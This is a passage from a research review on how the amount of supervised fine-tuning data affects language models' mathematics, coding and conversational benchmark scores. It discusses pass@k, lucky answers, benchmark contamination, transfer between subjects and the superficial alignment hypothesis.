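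| Training solutions | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | Problems solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 200 | 31.3 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 500 | 45.0 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 59.6 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 62.9 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 66.7 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 63.8 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 24 |
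| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 64.2 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 71.7 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 26 |

When the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 solutions, the number of problems solved at least once rose from 7 to 25. Sun and colleagues have evidence that most of this gain was not new ability. They also fine-tuned models on about 1,000 solutions from a single branch of mathematics, and accuracy on the medium problems was between 87.5% and 92.9% whether the branch was algebra, calculus, geometry or logic puzzles. A model is unlikely to learn geometry from calculus solutions, so it must have known most of the mathematics already. Fine-tuning probably taught it the habit of long, self-checking reasoning.

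Every run lasted five epochs with batches of 32, so the model trained on 100 solutions had about 16 updates and the one trained on 2,000 had about 310. Part of the early rise may simply come from longer training.

Beyond 2,000 solutions, the results look like what the reliability view predicts. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 38.5% to 64.6%, while the number of problems solved at least once hardly changed. Sun and colleagues say that hard problems have several hidden steps and that the models fail at one or another. They split a circle problem into four parts, which LIMO solved 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of 19% on the full problem, which LIMO solved in one of eight attempts.

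However, 26 is also the number of problems outside the extremely hard group. A model that solves all 26 at least once has only the four extremely hard problems left to gain, so the curve may flatten more because of the test's limited range than because of a limit in the model.

#### The extremely hard problems

Sun and colleagues report that none of their fine-tuned models solved any of the four hardest problems, whatever the size of the training set. Each model had eight attempts at each problem, and a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time. However, their own scores include one right answer from the 1,000-solution model, which had 128 attempts at these problems because they trained it four times.

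The researchers think these problems need unusual strategies that fine-tuning does not supply. One problem asks for the probability that an octagon with randomly colored red and blue corners can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. DeepSeek-R1 kept trying a standard counting formula that makes the problem much harder than going case by case. It could find the right count for one of the cases when the researchers gave it that case alone. Their fine-tuned models reasoned much as R1 did. GPT-4o-mini compared these models' solutions to medium problems with R1's and rated about half almost identical and the rest mostly similar.

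If students copy their teacher's approach this closely, more solutions from the same teacher may not help with problems on which that approach fails. On the hardest problems, R1 itself was right in 3 of 32 attempts, while STILL-3, a model that can run Python code while it reasons, was right in 8. So some models of early 2025 could sometimes solve these problems.

#### The missing experiment

No study seems to have varied only the amount of fine-tuning data and reported pass@k at large k for a recent model. Sun and colleagues stopped at eight attempts, or 32 for a few models. AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 plots results for up to 256 sampled answers from models trained on two data sets, but it doesn't list the scores. The larger set also differs in both questions and solutions per question. Li and colleagues' flat pass@256 is therefore still the most direct measurement, though it comes from short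 solutions and a model released in 2023.

### Lucky answers

Lucky guesses become more of a problem as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one at random would find the correct answer within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. If bad reasoning narrowed the choice to 100 equally likely numbers, including the correct one, 256 attempts would succeed 92% of the time. Such luck raises pass@k for both weak and strong models, which hides real differences between them. It also makes the curves look flatter, which favors the reliability view.

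Yue and colleagues read the solutions to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in at least one attempt but fewer than 5% of attempts, and 24 of these had at least one solution with sound reasoning. For AIME 2024, they first asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer without reasoning and dropped the 12 of 30 problems that it sometimes guessed correctly. Among the remaining problems, there were seven that the base model solved only rarely. Five of these had a sound solution, one did not, and one was unclear.

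Most of the base model's rare successes were therefore not lucky guesses, at least in this small sample. Yue and colleagues found similar results when they checked models trained by reinforcement learning, but they did not report a check of the distilled model, so it is unknown how many of a fine-tuned model's right answers are lucky. Lucky answers also matter in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), studies that count right answers at large k tend to find that it does not, while some that also score the reasoning are more optimistic.

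Programs are harder to get right by luck because they must pass a whole set of tests. Liu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model before and after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, but on recent LiveCodeBench problems it was still 5 points at k = 128. They attribute the difference to AIME's small range of answers, though the AIME scores may also have been nearing their maximum. They also point out that wrong programs pass when the tests are too simple.

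### Combining skills

Training may also affect whether a model can combine skills it already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that fine-tuning directly on complex tasks led models to memorise particular lines of reasoning, which worked badly on unfamiliar problems. When fine-tuning had first taught the component skills well enough, reinforcement learning could produce strategies not in the fine-tuning data. The paper recommends using fine-tuning data to teach basic skills, since solutions to complex problems are expensive to collect.

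Practice on separate skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them, though. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), some tasks required a model to switch between different skills and turn the result of one into the input of the next. Reinforcement learning on single skills gave little or no improvement on these tasks. Training on the combined tasks clearly improved performance on them, and worked about as well for the single skills as training on those skills alone.

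If supervised fine-tuning works the same way, the training set has to cover combinations of skills as well as individual skills. There are far more combinations, since a hundred skills make 9,900 ordered pairs. On the coverage view, this would explain why gains continue long after every skill has appeared in the data.

### What remains after reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to models fine-tuned on different data sets. Before this stage, the model fine-tuned on their largest set, with 2.2 million examples, scored 6.6 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one fine-tuned on a smaller set, the fifth of their seven. Afterward, the lead was 1.6 points. On LiveCodeBench, it shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6, even though the reinforcement learning included no code problems.

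The final gap on AIME is hard to distinguish from zero. Each score is an average over 64 rounds of answers with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. The stronger model had also begun to level off in the last stage.

This result best fits the reliability view. In Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the model samples a group of answers to each problem and learns from the contrast between right and wrong ones. If all the answers are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers and a success rate of 1%, that happens 92% of the time. The weaker model could therefore catch up most easily on problems it already solved sometimes, so much of the larger set's advantage on AIME 2024 was probably on such problems.

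Supporters of the coverage view can reply that reinforcement learning may also teach skills. On each of two LiveCodeBench versions, Liu and colleagues' final model, after reinforcement learning, solved more than ten problems that the fine-tuned model had failed in all 128 attempts. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' findings, and the two teams used different starting models and training methods. If the weaker model can learn missing skills this way, a shrinking gap does not show that it had those skills from the start.

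If extra data helped mainly by adding training, the gap would probably also shrink, because reinforcement learning gives both models many more updates. But Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned each model until its accuracy stopped rising, so too little fine-tuning is not an obvious reason for the original gap.

A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gives some support to the view that the content of the data matters. Before reinforcement learning, its mathematics scores were about the same as those of the model trained on the smaller set, and afterward the two were also close on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, however, the smaller-set model moved closer to the leading model, while DeepSeek's remained well behind. Liu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning cannot close the gap when the starting models differ greatly in quality. But the two weaker models started with similar scores, so those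 scores did not predict their different results on AIME 2025.

The narrowing may also depend on how much mathematics the base model has learned. Ding and colleagues found that reinforcement learning slightly widened the lead of the model fine-tuned on the largest dataset when they started from Llama-3.2-3B, which is much weaker than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

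## Whether the gains reach problems unlike the training data

As a training set grows, more of it is likely to resemble the test, so a model's score may rise from practice at one kind of problem even if the model is no better at mathematics or coding in general. This concern applies most directly to synthetic data, because developers often have a teacher model write new questions from a benchmark's own training set.

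### How training data comes to resemble the test

Li and colleagues made their 960,000 GSM8K-style examples this way, an average of about 128 per original question. In one original, Randy has 60 mango trees and five fewer than half as many coconut trees, and the task is to find the total. GPT-4 Turbo turned this into a question about Maria, who has 81 apple trees and four fewer than a third as many cherry trees. GSM8K's test questions are of the same kind as its training questions, so training a student model on such variations also prepares it for the test.

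*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", where test examples enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", where a developer targets a benchmark without using its test examples, for instance by generating similar ones.

Li and colleagues compared losses to check whether GSM8K's test questions had leaked into their model's training data. The model's loss was 0.52 on the test questions with new answers from GPT-4 Turbo, 0.50 on new questions that GPT-4 Turbo had written from the test questions, and 0.33 on training questions with new answers. The test questions were therefore no more familiar to the model than close imitations of them, which is good evidence against a leak. But the check cannot detect benchmaxxing, because that would make the test questions and their imitations equally familiar.

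### Early tests with short solutions

In *MuggleMath*, first titled "Query and response augmentation cannot help out-of-domain math reasoning generalization", Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT models rewrite each GSM8K training question in five ways, such as changing the numbers or adding a condition. Training on about 150,000 of the resulting examples raised LLaMA-2 7B's GSM8K score from 41.6% to 68.4%. The researchers then fine-tuned this model on the MATH training set, and it scored 8.4% on MATH, compared with 5.8% for a model trained only on MATH. When they started with an even larger set of GSM8K-style examples before fine-tuning on MATH, the MATH score was 6.0%, the same as when they started with just the original GSM8K problems.

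They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning on MATH-style examples first and on GSM8K second.

| MATH-style examples | MATH | GSM8K, after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 40.3 |
| 7,500 | 6.5 | 42.5 |
| 37,500 | 10.6 | 41.1 |
| 157,500 | 18.7 | 42.8 |
| 307,500 | 23.1 | 45.4 |

The full set added 5 points on GSM8K, while just 30,000 GSM8K-style examples brought the score to about 58%.

The GSM8K-style data helped on other sets of simple word problems. On one of them, SVAMP, the model scored 70.9%, compared with 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggest these sets are not very different from GSM8K. On TabMWP, where problems involve reading tables, the GSM8K-style data helped less than the MATH-style data.

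These experiments may understate transfer. LLaMA-2 7B could solve so few MATH problems that a modest improvement in its reasoning might not have shown up in the score. The second stage of fine-tuning may also have overwritten some of what the model learned in the first. In 2024 experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one kind of data at a time and found that scores on the other benchmarks also rose as the data grew. Even so, their GSM8K-trained models did much worse on MATH than their MATH-trained models did on GSM8K.

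Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for memorisation by comparing models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that they had people write to match GSM8K in difficulty. The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored almost the same on both sets. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. Xwin, the family that includes Li and colleagues' models, showed the same pattern to a lesser extent.

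Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests some memorisation. But there were exceptions, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also have collected training problems similar to GSM8K's, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

GSM1k is a much weaker test of transfer. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that had learned to solve only problems like GSM8K's would therefore do well on both benchmarks.

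### Leaks and rewordings since 2025

Benchmark problems still often leak into training data. *OpenDataArena* (2025) traced the origins of public training sets and found that some included whole benchmarks. One coding set contained a version of LiveCodeBench. Other developers then build on these sets, often without knowing what is in them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that some recent base models, when given a few examples from a benchmark, write out other test examples with their answers.

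Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured how much leaked benchmark questions can raise scores. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean reasoning data raised its average on six mathematics and science benchmarks by 11.3 points. When they added half of each benchmark's questions, with worked solutions, to the training data, the average rose by another 8.8 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the clean data added 18.6 points and the leaked questions another 7.4.

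The leak mattered mainly during fine-tuning. When the researchers put the test questions into a short round of reinforcement learning instead, the Qwen model scored about the same as it did after reinforcement learning without them.

Reworded test problems are hard to filter out. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which fine-tuned a model on 9.01 million examples, removed any example that contained at least half of a sample of eight-word phrases from a test problem. A filter like this would not match Maria's orchard with Randy's farm, because the two questions never share more than five words in a row. For mathematics and science benchmarks, *Rufus-Air* also searched for training examples close in meaning to a test problem and checked the matches by hand. The paper acknowledges that some leaks could remain.

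Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied these reworded problems, which they call semantic duplicates. They searched for them in all the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3, and fine-tuned models on both natural and synthetic ones. Scores also rose on problems from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, rewordings could raise these scores about as much as exact copies.

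This result is the best recent support for the sceptics, because training on data that standard filters miss raised a benchmark score without improving scores on similar tests. But Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned models on problems that only resembled the test problems and found no such gain, so similarity in topic alone is apparently not enough to produce it.

#### Problems newer than the model

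*Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, points out that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came out in September 2024 and AIME 2025 in February 2025, so the exam cannot have been in the model's pretraining data. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned this model on OpenThoughts3. When they increased the data from 100,000 to 1.2 million examples, its score rose by 12.3 points on AIME 2025 and 14.7 on AIME 2024. If the extra data had mainly helped the model recall problems from pretraining, its score on the older exam should have risen much more. However, OpenThoughts3 dates from later in 2025, so problems from AIME 2025 could still have leaked into the fine-tuning data.

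A better test would measure scores at several data set sizes, using problems newer than both the base model and the training set. No one seems to have published such a test. The *Rufus-Air* developers tracked their model's scores on AIME 2026 during fine-tuning, but a single run can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of longer training.

### A Hungarian school exam

Li and colleagues also tested their 70-billion-parameter models on the Hungarian national high school exam, which they had not used to generate any training data. The exam has 33 problems, and people graded the answers.

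| Training data | Exam score |
|---|---|
| 480,000 GSM8K-style examples | 22 |
| 120,000 MATH-style examples | 51 |
| 480,000 MATH-style examples | 59 |
| 240,000 of each | 65 |

The mixed set was no larger than the GSM8K-style set, so the 43-point difference between them must come from the kind of data. The mixed set's lead over the MATH-style set is only about two problems' worth of marks, which could be chance.

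The best model came within 3 points of GPT-4's 68%, so synthetic questions written from two benchmarks can prepare a model for a third test. But a model trained on nearly half a million examples of elementary arithmetic was still far behind on high-school problems. Only the two MATH-style rows show the effect of quantity, and their 8-point difference is also too small to be sure of on a 33-problem exam.

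A supporter of the coverage view would expect these results, because even a large set of GSM8K-style questions contains no high-school algebra or geometry. Within one subject, it is hard to tell whether training data helps by resembling the test or by teaching the skills the test requires, so tests in other subjects are more informative.

### Transfer to other subjects

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. Under the changed rule, supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's success rate from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a street-navigation task, they trained the model with compass directions and tested it with "left" and "right". Supervised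 fine-tuning lowered the share of correct moves from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

This is a hard test, because the new rule contradicts what the model has just practised. Research on mathematics and coding usually tests whether training on one subject helps with another, which is an easier test.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 public models and found that those fine-tuned on mathematics often got worse at other tasks. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, one on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B and the other with reinforcement learning. IFEval, in the last row, tests whether a model follows instructions.

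| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics helped with science questions but made the model worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues first attributed the difference to the training method. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they instead attribute good transfer to training on the model's own outputs, whether by reinforcement learning or supervised learning. If they are right, the problem is that another model wrote the solutions, as in most of the large data sets.

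#### A dip and a recovery

Ren and colleagues think that many such experiments stopped too early. They fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 long mathematics solutions, also generated by Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, their results were much the same as Huan and colleagues': large gains in mathematics, small gains in some other subjects, and worse instruction following. They then trained for eight epochs, and scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then rose above the base model's. The dip also appeared when they kept the learning rate constant, and when they trained on code instead of mathematics.

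Early in training, when the model's scores were lowest, its answers were longest and it kept exploring approaches that led nowhere. Later it gave shorter answers and checked its work more. Some of the early drop in scores may therefore come from unfinished answers, which also affected Kopiczko and colleagues' one-epoch models.

The recovery depended on the base model. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved less than the 14-billion-parameter one. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the length of the solutions without learning the reasoning.

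Whether the gains reached unfamiliar problems also depended on the training data. Ren and colleagues compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples each. Three paired the same mathematics questions with different solutions: Qwen3-32B's full reasoning, only its final write-up, or short human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection. The fourth came from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base's scores.

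| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0 | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final write-up only | 17.0 | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, short solutions by people | 14.0 | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 41.7 | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

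Training on solutions to a number game raised the AIME score by 27 points and also improved performance in coding and science. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned general habits such as backtracking and checking. A model needs enough mathematical knowledge to apply these habits. This may be why InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its size, gained less than one point on each of the two mathematics tests. Training on full reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

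Countdown is almost the same as the card game Chu and colleagues used, but their training data contained no long reasoning, which may partly explain why the results are so different.

The table also suggests that leaked test questions don't fully explain the AIME gain. Ren and colleagues took their questions from a collection that draws on NuminaMath 1.5, which may overlap with AIME 2024, according to *Seirênes*. But all three mathematics sets had the same questions, and only the one with full reasoning raised the AIME score by much. Leaked questions and answers alone would probably have raised the score with the other two sets as well.

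Researchers still disagree about whether the gains extend to problems unlike the training data. A survey by Yu and colleagues lists limited generalisation among the basic weaknesses of standard fine-tuning, but it also cites evidence that longer chains of thought transfer better.

### How much of the rise resemblance can explain

Leaked test problems probably account for only a small part of the large gains. LLaMA-2 7B's GSM8K score rose by 33 points as its fine-tuning data grew from 7,500 to 960,000 examples, while no model in Zhang and colleagues' study lost much more than 8 points on new problems. But a gain of a few points at the end of a curve could come entirely from leaks.

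Much of the gain comes from training on the same kind of problem as the test, especially when solutions are short. In the MuggleMath experiments, 150,000 GSM8K-style examples raised GSM8K scores by 27 points, while twice as many MATH-style examples raised them by 5. By that rough measure, about four-fifths of the gain depended on the data resembling the test. A poor match between training data and test may also explain Dong and colleagues' irregular HumanEval curves.

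Much more of the gain extends to problems unlike the training data when models are trained on long chains of thought. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 long coding solutions from OpenThoughts3.

| Training data | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Long mathematics solutions | 51.3 | 17.6 |
| Long coding solutions | 45.6 | 29.4 |

Training on coding data produced 89% of the AIME gain that mathematics data did, and training on mathematics data produced 60% of the coding gain that coding data did. About a tenth of the gain in mathematics and two-fifths of the gain in coding therefore depended on using data from the same subject, though the two datasets also had different teacher models.

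Those shares come from sets of 20,000 examples, and at that size a model may mostly be learning to reason at length. The shares could be larger with more training data. After training on all of OpenThoughts3, which is mostly mathematics and code, Guha and colleagues' model was much better at coding but did worse than before on Humanity's Last Exam.

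## Why the rise is clearer in maths and code than in conversation

Mathematics and coding scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data, but extra data often seems to help conversation much less. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of training conversations, for example, most of the gain in general ability came within about the first thousand.

### A thousand examples

The best-known result of this kind comes from *LIMA*, a 2023 project in which researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. They picked 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit story-writing forum, took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Human judges then compared LIMA's responses with those of other chatbots on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least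 as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

To test whether more data helped, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on sets of Stack Exchange answers, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest, and had ChatGPT grade the responses from 1 to 6. The grades did not improve as the sets grew. However, with 2,000 examples in each set, filtering the answers for quality raised the average grade by 0.5, and Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something.

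The researchers take these results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. But all of their scores came from people or models judging whole responses, so the experiments could not show whether a small set is also enough for getting calculations right.

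### Format first, reasoning later

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models for three epochs on increasingly large sets, starting at 100 examples. The full sets had 7,500 GSM8K problems, 10,000 coding exercises, 2,700 factual questions, and two collections of instructions, Conifer with 5,000 examples and Dolly with 15,000. Only 900 of the factual questions used for training took two steps to answer, but all the factual questions in the test did. The researchers fitted a power law to each model's accuracy on each task. The table uses those fits to show the relative change in score, as a percentage, for each doubling of the data.

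| Training data | Test | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 9.5 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| Factual questions | Multi-step questions | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| Coding exercises | HumanEval+ | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| Conifer instructions | IFEval | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Dolly instructions | IFEval | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Raghavendra and colleagues report that scores rose more regularly on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions than on instruction following, which they call subjective. But their instruction-following test, IFEval, is not very subjective, since a program checks whether each response obeys the instructions. Scores on IFEval also didn't always grow more slowly. According to the fitted curves, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds 4.5 points in mathematics for Llama-3 8B, 3.3 in instruction following with the Conifer training data, and only 1.1 in coding.

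The two instruction sets, Conifer and Dolly, gave quite different curves on the same test, IFEval. Conifer's prompts are full of constraints, as IFEval's are, while Dolly's are mostly ordinary questions such as how to start running. The slope therefore depends on how well the data matches the test as well as on the subject.

To find out what the models were learning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors in Llama-3 models' answers to the mathematics and multi-step questions. After fine-tuning on just 100 examples, the models had nearly stopped making format errors, such as leaving out the sub-questions that the training solutions contain. Reasoning errors, and arithmetic errors in mathematics, kept falling as the training data grew to the full set.

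They add that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 in mathematics) more closely than format errors (0.93). This is weak evidence because it covers only a few training-set sizes, and most wrong answers must contain a reasoning or arithmetic error anyway. The timing is more convincing. After the first 100 examples, the models improved mostly at something other than format, which could be either new reasoning or more reliable use of old reasoning. Longer training may also have contributed, since 100 examples gave about 150 updates and all of GSM8K about 1,400.

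In another experiment, the researchers wrote questions about 100 news events that were too recent for Llama-3 8B to know. When they put the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly. After they fine-tuned it on the older factual questions, it answered 71% correctly. The fine-tuning also taught the model to restate the event before answering, so part of the gain may come from the answer format.

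### Tests of the hypothesis since 2025

"Knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" are vague terms, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measure of information. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

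where P is a program that can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added parameters. The hypothesis then means that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough to get a good score from a pretrained model.

This is true on GSM8K, where none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% without help, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes it reached 78.4%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that doing a task well can take little information even when doing it as well as possible takes far more, so Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves do not refute this form of the hypothesis. However, this form no longer predicts that scores will level off after a few examples, so it cannot explain why conversation would differ from mathematics.

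The shortest program they found that brought the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best score had about 5 million bits for GSM8K, which tests maths, and 25 million for IFEval, which tests instruction following. This order is unexpected, because if following instructions were mainly a matter of format, one would expect it to need the shorter program. Shorter programs may exist for both, so the true order could be different.

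*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) further supports the division between style and reasoning. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. Such changes were enough to make a model safer and less toxic, but left a gap in mathematics and factual accuracy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that training only this layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so the gap may come from the method. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar division. A little fine-tuning on form alone prepared a 1-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning.

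*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on either 1,000 or 20,000 examples from mathematics, coding and general data sets, and found no consistent advantage in accuracy for the larger sets. This result combines all the subjects, so it could hide gains from mathematics data on mathematics tests. In the paper's main experiments with 1,000 examples, LIMA's carefully chosen data did no better than two ordinary sets, Alpaca and UltraChat.

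### How the scoring affects the curve

Conversational ability might only appear to level off, because judges stop noticing improvements. If so, preference scores should also miss differences in mathematics. An experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues tests this. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems, then had GPT-4o choose between their answers to the GSM8K test.

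| Training data | Correct answers | Answers GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| GSM8K, 1,000 examples | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. On the multi-step questions, by contrast, it preferred the more accurate model. The test used only one amount of data, so it does not show how preference scores in mathematics would change with the amount of data.

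*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) shows why a judge might behave like this. The researchers altered one model's responses in several ways and had a GPT model judge them again. Making the tone sarcastic cut the score by 96%, while changing an important fact in each response cut it by only 13%. A model can learn an acceptable tone from few examples, and more examples would then do little to raise its score from such a judge.

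The reverse test is to use exact benchmarks to score models trained on conversation, and here the evidence conflicts. Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3 8B fine-tuned on different public data sets. Scores for knowledge, instruction following and safety rose with the size of the set, and only the judge's preferences did not. But the data sets also differed in content, so the scores may have risen because the larger sets covered more of what the benchmarks test.

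*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) varied the amount of training data drawn from a single mixture of ChatGPT conversations. Human ratings soon levelled off. Scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the factual questions in Natural Questions also stayed flat or fell, so exact scoring revealed no gains that the human raters had missed. The scoring method is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the rise is clearer in maths and code, although the models trained for only one epoch, which may have limited what they learned.

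Preference scores do not always level off. In *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), Llama-3 8B kept improving on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares responses, as the training set grew from 100,000 to a million synthetic instructions. In *Infinity Instruct* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved with more data in both conversation and subjects such as mathematics, with marked gains on MATH and GSM8K. The smaller training sets favored the examples that a scoring model rated highest, so the extra examples helped despite their lower ratings. LIMA's plateau may therefore be partly due to its single source of data or its six-point scale.

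### Long chains of steps

One wrong step usually makes a mathematics answer wrong, so a small improvement in accuracy per step can produce a large rise in the share of correct answers. A judge who gives partial credit for a mostly sound response would see a gain closer to the small improvement per step.

This explanation predicts faster growth on tasks with more steps, and Raghavendra and colleagues' results fit it only partly. As predicted, scores on the multi-step questions rose more slowly than scores on GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps. But coding scores grew slowest for two of the three models, even though a single bad line can make a program fail. A direct test, which no one seems to have published, would score responses to requests with several requirements both with partial credit and as all-or-nothing, and compare how the two scores change as the set of training conversations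 grows.

### Rare skills and separate facts

On the coverage view, gains in conversation should level off early if conversation needs fewer rare skills than mathematics. That it needs fewer is doubtful, since *Infinity Instruct* sorted instructions by the abilities they require and ended up with more than 15,000 categories.

Conversation may instead involve so many separate skills that a broad training set covers hardly any of the ones a given test measures. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on 100,000 ChatGPT responses on varied subjects did not improve accuracy on Natural Questions, while training on about 6,000 synthetic questions like those in the test improved it greatly. A curve can therefore be flat either because the model already has the skills a test needs or because new examples seldom teach any of them.

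In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested how much more training examples help when the same questions are put in different formats. They fine-tuned T5 models, an earlier family from Google, on questions from Natural Questions in three formats. In one, the model had to find the answer in a passage. In another, it had a list of possible answers but no passage, and in the third it had only the question. The table gives the 800-million-parameter model's scores, which measure how much its answers overlap with the correct ones.

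| Format | 32 examples | 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in a passage | 64.6 | 79.4 |
| Choose from a list | 55.2 | 70.3 |
| Question only | 9.6 | 11.8 |

Kirstain and colleagues suggest that methods such as eliminating unlikely answers carry over between questions, whereas knowing one fact rarely helps with another. Mathematics problems are like the first two formats in this respect, although the model has to write its own answer. The question usually contains the numbers and conditions needed to solve it, and a method learned on one problem often works on others.

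### More than one good response

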